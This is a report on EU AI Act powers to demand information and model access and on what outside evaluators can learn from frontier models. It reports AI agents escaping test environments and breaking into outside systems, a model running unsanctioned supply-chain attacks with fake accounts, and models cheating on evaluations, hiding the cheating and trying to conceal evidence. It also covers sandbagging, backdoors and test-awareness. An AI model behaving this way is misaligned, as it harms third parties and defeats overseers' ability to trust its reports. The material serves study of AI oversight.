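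Voluntary access can be quick, and engineers may talk more freely when their answers aren't part of an investigation. But the company chooses the model and the conditions, and it can end the arrangement. A regulator that relies on voluntary access also has a reason to avoid annoying the companies it supervises.

The Act lets the AI Office open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a formal request. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* also allows such a dialogue before the AI Office demands access to a model, so that it can learn about internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. If the AI Office learns which versions of a model exist and which logs the company keeps, it can ask for the right ones, which can save both sides trouble.

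Article 91 lets the Commission require a provider to hand over the documentation it must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information needed to assess whether it complies. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Ignoring a request can also lead to a fine. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

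The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs the procedure, also covers continuous reporting. Where a provider shares information in real time or near real time through a programming interface, the Commission defines the method and duration. In principle, this could give the Commission a live feed of usage figures from a closed model.

#### The requests of August 2026

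The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, within a month of gaining the power to do so. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that is probably too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August, citing a Commission spokesman. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, posted about them on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 August.

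According to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), the Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received requests, but it didn't name them. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data, as reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq counts more than 30 in the copyright group alone, but that looks like the total for both groups.

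The safety questions covered how providers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, how they use outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission enclosed guidance on conducting external evaluations. The copyright requests went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

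Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so some of the requests may concern open-weight models, but the Commission hasn't said which models they cover. The Commission didn't write to every provider. Virkkunen explained that it had already been in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). A company that didn't receive a request may therefore have been unusually cooperative.

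By 9 November the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission hasn't published the replies.

#### The follow-up to OpenAI and Anthropic

The follow-up questions concerned accidents during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which recounts Euronews' reporting.

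Virkkunen said on 9 November that the Commission had sent both companies more specific questions on Friday, 6 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the Commission's approach to October. There may have been more than one letter. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) reports that the Commission sent each company two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November.

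The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had affected Europe. It had already received incident reports, but they didn't give it an overall picture. Virkkunen told ECO and other outlets that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

That last remark points to a weakness in any system of information requests. A fine can push a company to disclose its records and be careful about their accuracy, but it can't produce a record of something the company never noticed. If a provider doesn't log what its agents do during tests, even an honest and complete reply to the AI Office will lack that information.

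#### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. It exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and this exemption arguably covers laboratory accidents. If the exemption is read broadly, the AI Office would have no clear right to information about a model until its release.

The opposite argument, that the Act covers work done before release, seems stronger where it rests on Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. The duty to notify can also begin before training, which would be odd if the Act ignored everything that happens before release. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A provider would also have more trouble invoking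 the exemption if the model in the test was already on sale.

A model that never reaches the EU market is a difficult case because its developer may not be a provider for that model, even if it is a provider for other models. The Code helps somewhat because signatories agree to assess risks throughout development, but it applies through their commitments and can't determine how far the Act extends.

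### Access to the model under Article 92

Documents and answers come from the provider, and the AI Office may want to see for itself. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a general-purpose model, after consulting the Board of member-state representatives, on either of two grounds:

- to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient;
- to investigate systemic risks at Union level from a model with systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.

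The Commission must try requesting information before it can evaluate a model for compliance. It doesn't have to do this before evaluating a model to investigate systemic risk, so it could move straight to testing if it had reason to think a model was dangerous, even if the provider's documentation was in order.

#### Alerts from the scientific panel

The panel consists of 60 independent experts, with Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford as lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Under Article 90, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions to be classified as a model with systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then use its powers to investigate, but doesn't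 have to.

The panel can't order a provider to hand anything over, but it can ask the Commission to send an information request on its behalf if it needs the information for its work. Otherwise, its members can study a closed model only through the public service and whatever the company has published. Alerts are therefore likely to be easier to substantiate for open-weight models, but that isn't evidence that either kind is more dangerous.

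The AI Office can also learn of problems from people who work with or for a provider. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can file complaints about its provider, and the Commission has set up a separate tool for whistleblowers. An employee's account may be the only outside check on a closed model's internal tests until the Commission asks for access.

#### What the Commission can demand

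Article 92 itself mentions access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another, and is how most business customers use a closed model. The European Commission's implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, is much more specific. Under its Article 2, access may include:

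- use of the model through an API, or internal access;
- the source code and the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while the model is running.

Access may extend to everything the provider's own employees can use, and the regulation doesn't treat that as an upper limit. It must still be appropriate to the evaluation's aims. The Commission would have trouble justifying a demand for the weights if it only wanted to check whether a chatbot refuses certain questions, because it can do that by asking the chatbot those questions.

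The list does not explicitly mention training data or customers' usage logs. An Article 91 request seems the more natural way to obtain them, at least where they bear on compliance. The distinction matters most for open-weight models, because such material is most of what the Commission still needs from the provider.

A provider might challenge a demand for weights in court, because Article 92 names source code but not weights, and an implementing regulation can set out how a power works but can't enlarge it. The Commission has a good answer, since the phrase "further appropriate technical means" is broad, but no court has yet decided the point.

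The decision requesting access must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the time limit. It can also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. Without such minimums, a provider could formally comply while making a serious evaluation impossible. For example, if the Commission wanted a model to attempt 500 tasks 20 times each and the provider allowed 100 attempts a day, the 10,000 attempts would take 100 days, and the provider might have replaced the model by then. The regulation separately forbids technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

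#### Logging

The Commission may require the provider to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A provider that can read the test questions can train the model to answer them safely without making it any safer elsewhere, and the questions become useless for testing its next model. If the evaluation covers bioweapons, the questions themselves may be sensitive.

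Limiting logs creates a security risk because companies use them to detect intruders. Someone who stole an evaluator's credentials would have powerful, unmonitored access to a model. The words "to the extent necessary" leave room for a compromise. For example, the provider could record who connected and when, but not what they asked.

#### Who does the testing

The Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, or under the EU's ordinary procurement rules. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

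When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources shared with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier appointments by the Commission. Each expert declares their interests and must stay independent throughout the appointment.

Many of the people best able to test frontier models have recently been paid to do so by the companies that make them. Irregular, for instance, worked with Anthropic on the tests in which Anthropic's models got onto the internet. Under the regulation, the Commission must take such contracts into account, but they don't automatically disqualify an evaluator. Applying this rule strictly would exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, while applying it leniently would let providers argue that a competitor's contractor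 was examining their secrets.

Experts must protect the confidentiality of what they see, and the Commission must check that they have adequate information security, or access to it, before appointing them. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also binds them to professional secrecy. The provider can raise reasoned objections to an expert's suitability but cannot veto the expert. The Commission may end an appointment because of those objections only if they prove "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the criteria. It may also end an appointment if the expert's information security lapses or a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on their independence.

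#### Whether the Commission has used the power

In early December 2026, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies. It therefore hadn't ordered access to either company's models by then. The statement doesn't cover other providers, but there is no public sign that the Commission has used Article 92 against any of them.

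The Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January 2027, according to the same report. It fines companies through formal proceedings, but it can demand information or access without opening them.

The Commission is meanwhile building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until these are ready, the right to demand a model's weights may be less useful than it appears, because the Commission needs somewhere safe to store the weights.

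### Where the powers run out

Articles 91 and 92 bind the provider, or its representative in the EU. When the provider also trained the model, this covers nearly everyone with useful evidence. It works badly when the developer has excluded the EU market and another company has become the provider, because the developer can then decline the Commission's request for the training record.

A developer with no duty to cooperate might also hesitate to help because its trade secrets could be shown to experts hired by another company. If the European Commission opens proceedings against a provider, that provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can gain access to the documents on file, under strict terms. The Commission's regulation treats anyone who voluntarily supplied documents for those proceedings as having agreed to this. The developer can ask for protection of its business secrets,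 and the Commission can withhold documents in exceptional cases, but it would be safer for the developer not to supply them.

Requests can also be harder to enforce against providers outside the EU. The Commission can fine these providers, and a large company with European customers has strong reasons to pay and cooperate. A small laboratory that publishes weights from abroad and earns nothing in Europe has much less to lose, and its EU representative can't provide access to a server on another continent.

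National authorities supervise most AI systems, including those built on other companies' general-purpose models, but they cannot themselves send an Article 91 request or demand model access under Article 92. If an authority investigating a recruitment tool suspects that the fault lies in the underlying model, it has to ask the AI Office, which must weigh the request against its other work.

The AI Office's capacity may matter as much as its legal powers. When the Code appeared in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They had assumed that only five to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, which fits the ten or so that received safety questions in 2026. But each provider may have several models, with reports that change every few months. Virkkunen told TVN24 that evaluation was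 becoming harder as models advanced and required a high level of expertise and enough time.

A copy of a closed model's weights is the most sensitive thing the Commission can demand. A thief could run the model without the provider's filters or monitoring, and could retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Signatories must keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the files and restrict who can access them. A copy held by the Commission or an outside expert gives attackers another target, which the provider can't supervise.

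The Commission can reduce this risk by leaving the weights with the provider and either sending evaluators to the provider's premises or testing over a secure connection. Both options make the Commission more dependent on the provider, which controls the machines and could in principle watch the tests or give the evaluators a different version from the one its customers use. An evaluator with direct access to the hosting infrastructure could check for this, but few people outside the large developers know those systems well enough to do it. If the model is open-weight, a thief gains nothing by stealing the Commission's copy, because the weights are already public.

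## What each level of access can show

With black-box access, an outside tester can study a closed model by sending it questions and reading the answers. With white-box access, the tester can also examine and change the numbers inside the model. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probabilities behind an answer. The Commission needs to know what each kind of access would add, because any access it demands under Article 92 has to suit the aim of the evaluation.

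The argument that auditors need more than a model's answers to their questions goes back to Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access and shows how the system really behaves. The two positions are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient.

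*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the levels of access above that minimum. It treats access to the model, information about it and time to test it separately, because a developer can provide a lot of one and little of the others.

### Queries alone

If a model does something dangerous in a black-box test, the assessor knows the model is capable of it, at least under the conditions of the test. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results from a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research part of the network in every run they completed. The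 conditions helped them somewhat, because there were no human defenders and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

A failure is much harder to interpret, and an assessor who can only query the model can easily take the result of a poor test as evidence that the model is harmless. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but it may have lacked the skill or may have needed better tools or a larger budget. In separate work, AISI found that an agent's measured capability changes when it is allowed to use more computing. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI described even the Astra results as a minimum.

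Queries also cover only a tiny share of possible inputs. Someone may have trained a model to behave normally until it receives a particular phrase (a backdoor), and a tester who never sends that phrase will find nothing wrong. Charnock and colleagues, citing Casper's paper, report that black-box methods have been unreliable at detecting backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

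### Visible reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Customers of a closed model may see only a summary of these steps, or nothing. The full version helps a tester tell a refusal from a lack of ability. It may also reveal sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Without the full version, a tester may attribute a wrong answer to inability when the model had worked out the right one.

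A chain of thought that shows no misconduct is only weak evidence of good behaviour. AISI found that every model it examined had attempted to cheat in its capability tests. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their chain of thought and didn't reliably admit it when asked. A tester who reads the reasoning but doesn't check the model's actions could therefore miss much of the cheating.

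### Output probabilities

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one, usually with some randomness. If a tester can see these probabilities, they can calculate how likely an answer is without waiting for it to appear. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of the tokens *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>*T*</sub>, the probability is

*P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*y*<sub>1</sub> | *x*) × *P*(*y*<sub>2</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>) × … × *P*(*y*<sub>*T*</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*T*−1</sub>).

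Suppose a dangerous instruction is 20 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of one half. The whole instruction then has a probability of 0.5<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. A tester who can see the token probabilities can work this out with one calculation, while a tester limited to queries would need roughly three million attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the instruction at least once.

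Without them, a tester might conclude from a few thousand harmless samples that the model never gives the instruction, although a service with millions of users could produce it every day. The calculation covers only one exact wording, so the chance that the model gives the same information in any wording is higher.

Charnock and colleagues point out that probabilities also make capability estimates less noisy, so a tester can learn more from fewer samples. This helps when the developer has allowed only a week for testing.

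### Fine-tuning and helpful-only versions

A model that refuses a request may still be able to answer it. To find out, a tester can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, or use a helpful-only version supplied by the developer.

A helpful-only version is usually quicker to test, but the tester has to trust that it is otherwise the same model. Fine-tuning also shows how easily someone else could remove the refusals, which matters if customers can fine-tune the model or download its weights. But it can overstate the original model's capabilities if the training examples teach the model something new. Testers can check for this by fine-tuning an older, weaker model on the same examples and seeing whether it improves as much.

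If a tester has neither, they may report that a model lacks dangerous knowledge when it has only learned to withhold it. If they have only the helpful-only version, they can't say what an ordinary customer could get the model to do. OpenAI made a similar point about the Zero Energy result. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, it replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the released one had stricter safeguards. That is a fair point about the risk from the public service, but it has little bearing on the risk if someone steals the weights or finds a way round the safeguards.

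### Activations and gradients

Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes an input. Gradients measure how a small change in one number would affect the result. A tester with access to both can search for inputs that produce a dangerous answer far more efficiently than by guessing. The tester can also alter the activations and see what the model does.

The tester can also train a probe, a small program that detects patterns in the activations. Given enough examples of honest and dishonest answers, a probe may learn to tell them apart even when someone reading the text could not. But it may instead learn some other difference between the examples, so the tester has to try it on new cases before relying on it.

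White-box access matters most for assessing loss of control. A model that recognises a test can behave well during the test, and a tester who sees only its outputs may conclude that it always behaves that way. White-box methods may help the tester detect this, but most of the evidence for them comes from open models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

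### Training data and past test results

A model can score well on a test because the answers were in its training data. OpenAI was concerned about this with ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI then built a new version from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and exploited two unreported flaws. Those two are the best evidence of real skill, since they are unlikely to have been in its training data.

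An outsider who doesn't know what was in the training data can't easily rule out memorisation. They may also underestimate what the model knows. If a developer says it removed the dangerous biology papers, a tester may assume the knowledge is gone, but the filter may have missed some papers or the model may have learned the same material from other sources. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose how much of the data has both beneficial and harmful uses, and estimate how much of it got past the filters.

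Past test results help a tester find weak spots and avoid repeating work. They can also expose selective reporting. If a developer ran a test ten times and published only the best run, an outsider who sees only that run will draw the wrong conclusion, even though the published number is accurate. Developers sometimes offer an assurance instead of sharing their results. OpenAI once told METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. This was better than nothing, but METR couldn't use it to check how OpenAI had done the internal tests.

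### The safeguards around the deployed model

A company that serves a closed model usually also runs classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers. It may also monitor accounts and restrict which tools the model can use. Tests of the model alone can't show whether these defences work.

Testing defences from the outside is possible but slow, because a blocked request doesn't reveal which defence blocked it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The access helped CAISI's team understand the system's architecture, and the team later attacked the released product.

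Testers found two security flaws in an AI agent that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. A tester who had checked each defence separately might have concluded that the product was secure.

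### Who can get which evidence

The table compares these kinds of evidence across four situations. "By agreement" means the outsider needs the developer's consent unless a regulator uses its legal powers.

| Evidence | Closed model, assessed by its developer | Closed model, assessed by an outsider | Open-weight model | Model released with its data and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Yes | Yes after release; by agreement before | Yes | Yes |
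| Visible reasoning | Yes, if the model produces it | Often partial; full version by agreement | Yes, if the model produces it | Yes, if the model produces it |
| Output probabilities | Yes | Through some services; otherwise by agreement | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Through some services, often with restrictions; otherwise by agreement | Yes | Yes |
| Activations and gradients | Yes | By agreement, and rarely given | Yes | Yes |
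| Helpful-only version | Yes, if it has made one | By agreement | Only if published, but fine-tuning may produce something similar | As for open-weight, or by repeating the training without the refusal stage |
| Training data | Yes | Public summary; more by agreement | Public summary; more by agreement | Yes, as far as the release is complete |
| Past test results | Yes | Published results; more by agreement | Published results; more by agreement | Published results; more by agreement |
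| Safeguards around the deployed model | Yes | Can attack them from outside; details by agreement | Those published with the model; each host may add its own | Those published with the model; each host may add its own |

Publishing the weights gives outsiders nearly everything in the first five rows but little in the last three, and they can test the model without anyone's permission. Releasing the data and code as well covers one of those last three rows, but a developer can publish every training document and still withhold unfavourable test results. Repeating the training of a frontier model would also cost far more than most assessors could afford.

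### What the Code requires

Much of this is a commitment in Appendix 3 of the Code, as published on the Future of Life Institute's site. Evaluations must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant malicious users could. They must also match how people are likely to use the model, including its tools. A signatory whose safety case relies on a particular safeguard must test that safeguard under attack.

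Appendix 3.4 sets out what the testers need, whether they work for the provider or not:

- **Access.** It must be adequate for the evaluation. As appropriate, this includes activations, gradients, raw outputs, the chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards.
- **Information.** The testers get the system prompt and other specifications, relevant training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate to the risk and the method.
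- **Time.** They need enough to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Code's figure of at least 20 business days is an example, not a fixed minimum.
- **Compute and staff.** The budget must allow long runs, parallel runs and repeats. There must also be engineers to find software bugs and refusals that lower a score artificially.

The teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. The Code's examples of a suitable qualification include a doctorate or three years' work in the field.

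Appendix 3.5 also requires testing by independent external evaluators. They need the same qualities, secure systems of their own and an agreement to protect any commercial secrets they will see. The signatory must give them the resources in Appendix 3.4, and it can't store or analyse their inputs and outputs without their express permission.

A signatory can go ahead without an external evaluation in two cases. The first is when it has shown that the model is as safe as an earlier one. The second is when it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but couldn't appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

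The phrase "as appropriate" is open to much dispute. To make it more concrete, Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels and match each to a standard in the Code.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Queries, reasoning, helpful-only version, versions from during training, classifiers on or off | Topics in the training data, system prompt and tools, statements about internal results, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
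| AL2, "state of the art" | Also fine-tuning, output probabilities, sampling controls, classifier responses | Also tool configurations, sampling settings, detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | Large gains in capability |
| AL3, "more innovative" | Also activations, gradients, custom training objectives, direct access to classifiers | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or when release depends on the result |

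This is their reading of the Code, not the Commission's, and it may be too generous in treating AL1 as the least a signatory can offer. The Code's first recital states that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. AL2 therefore looks like the more natural starting point for a new frontier model.

Evaluators have often had less than even the lowest level of access. The external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, had about a week to test the models. A week is enough to run existing tests and find obvious problems, but rarely enough to build new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

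### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated attack

In September 2026, AISI published a pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra on supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. AISI set the model hacking challenges in a simulation and watched whether it attacked software outside the permitted area.

Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the test environment had no internet connection and that the model started with a summary of earlier failed attempts at the challenge. In some runs, the model found a piece of third-party software, wrote malicious code for it and created false identities to submit the code. To win over the reviewer, it sent harmless contributions first and posted supportive comments from other false accounts.

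According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried such an attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, which should block this kind of activity. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope.

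AISI's technical report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), gives three reasons to treat the percentages cautiously. The team sorted the runs into stages by hand afterwards, and GPT-5.5 had fewer runs. Some runs used up their budget at an early stage, such as creating a false identity, so longer runs might have produced more complete attacks.

Astra often asked for permission to attack and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval even when it had written in its visible reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The success rate couldn't show this, and a tester who saw only the messages might have attributed it to a misunderstanding.

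The main difficulty is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and acted differently because of them. It could have been more reckless because nothing was at stake, or more careful because someone might be watching. AISI concluded from the transcripts and earlier incidents that Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, but didn't estimate how often.

OpenAI's own results seem to contradict AISI's. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol, and OpenAI calls Astra the better aligned model. Both findings can be true because AISI drew on earlier incidents and started the model from a point where honest attempts had failed, while most coding tasks offer little reason to attack anyone. A regulator that had only one of these results could easily misjudge the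 model. OpenAI also acknowledges that its alignment results are limited by the model's awareness of being tested.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cost of cheating

METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would take. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the test set has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to an entire day. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

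*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried this on GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs.

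| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The 270-hour figure is an extrapolation because, with so many long tasks counted as solved, the curve doesn't fall to one half anywhere near the task lengths METR tested. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

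Deeper access to the model wouldn't have settled this. METR could already query the model, read its full chain of thought and use a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. The problem was that the model could cheat on the tasks, and people can reasonably disagree about what a successful cheat proves. It shows some skill at finding flaws in software, but not that the model could have done the work it was given. AISI also found that Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of its cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

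METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI had shared. An outsider without those results would have had little more than a range from 11 to 270 hours.

METR was somewhat reassured about loss of control by how openly Sol misbehaved, reasoning that if OpenAI could catch the cheating, it would probably catch something worse. That argument weakens as models get better at hiding what they do, and Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR acknowledges that a future model that misbehaves less often might only have learned to avoid detection. It writes that an evaluator could tell the difference only with deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release doesn't provide.

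### Developers' objections to deeper access

Developers worry first about theft. Someone with enough access to a model's probabilities can work out details of its design, and access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reconstruct parts of the model. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model or study its classifiers will also learn how to defeat its safeguards, and that knowledge is valuable to a criminal.

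Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can have deep access while the weights stay with the developer. The developer can also give evaluators accounts that expire, limit each person's access to what they need, and record who did what. But detailed records fit badly with Appendix 3.5 because they could reveal the test questions. More advanced methods would hide each side's secrets from the other, but they aren't yet efficient enough to rely on for very large models.

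Testing can also hurt outsiders. In 2026, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled.

This is a serious objection to careless testing, but a weaker one to deep access. OpenAI explains that AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. The software developer Simon Willison found the outcome unsurprising because the connection was open and the classifiers were disabled. Cutting the connection would have prevented the attacks, but isolation can make a test's results less convincing. The Astra test, for example, harmed nobody because it ran in a simulation, which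 is also the main reason to doubt its results.

Trade secrets are another concern, because an evaluator may work for several developers and unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Developers usually address this with a confidentiality agreement, but that can give them some control over what the public learns. METR tested Sol under such an agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR states that the review didn't change its conclusions, and that it understood the review was meant to protect confidential information. It also warns that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information.

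The last objection is that access takes up engineers' time. They have to set it up and answer questions, often in the busiest weeks before a release. The model may also change so much in 20 business days that the evaluators end up testing the wrong version. Standard terms and a single contact person would save some time. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies today, and developers have already offered fine-tuning, output probabilities and details of their safeguards to some outsiders, which supports that view. AL3 is harder to judge until someone has tried it on a closed model.

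## Testing an open-weight model without its developer

Publishing a model's weights removes most of the obstacles that outside evaluators face with closed models. The developer can't see the test questions, delay the report or change the model during the test. Other laboratories can also repeat the test on the same files years later, whereas the developer of a closed model may have withdrawn it by then. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, lists safety research, including some by the institute's own staff, among the benefits of open weights.

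For a regulator, this is a strong argument for openness. But someone who tests a model without its developer must manage without the training record and the developer's own results, and must pay for everything. A careful assessor would take six steps:

1. Confirm exactly which version of the model they have.
2. Run it on hardware they control.
3. Bring out the most it can do.
4. Test it with its safeguards removed, because users can remove them too.
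5. Compare it with closed models.
6. Record what they still don't know.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, did most of this, but not the fourth step, with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the set-up in detail. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

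### The version and the hardware

One model name can cover several sets of weights. GLM-5.3 also has a smaller "Flash" version, and other people upload altered copies of popular models. An assessor should download the files from the developer's official page and record a hash of each one. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does, so anyone repeating the test can use it to check that they have the same weights.

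Developers often publish weights with 16 bits per number, while online services round them to 8 bits to save memory, which can slightly weaken the model. CAISI tested the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to customers. It checked whether rounding or a configuration error had distorted the results by repeating two of Z.ai's published tests, one in science and one in mathematics, and it reproduced the developer's scores.

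Precision also affects the cost. A model with 800 billion parameters takes up 1,600 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 800 at 8 bits. An Nvidia H200, one of the chips CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes of memory. The assessor would need at least 12 of them for the 16-bit version and six for the 8-bit version, not counting the memory needed for the text the model is processing.

An assessor who doesn't read the developer's instructions may underestimate a model, because small choices such as the prompt can lower its scores. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and the scores were 5–10% lower without it.

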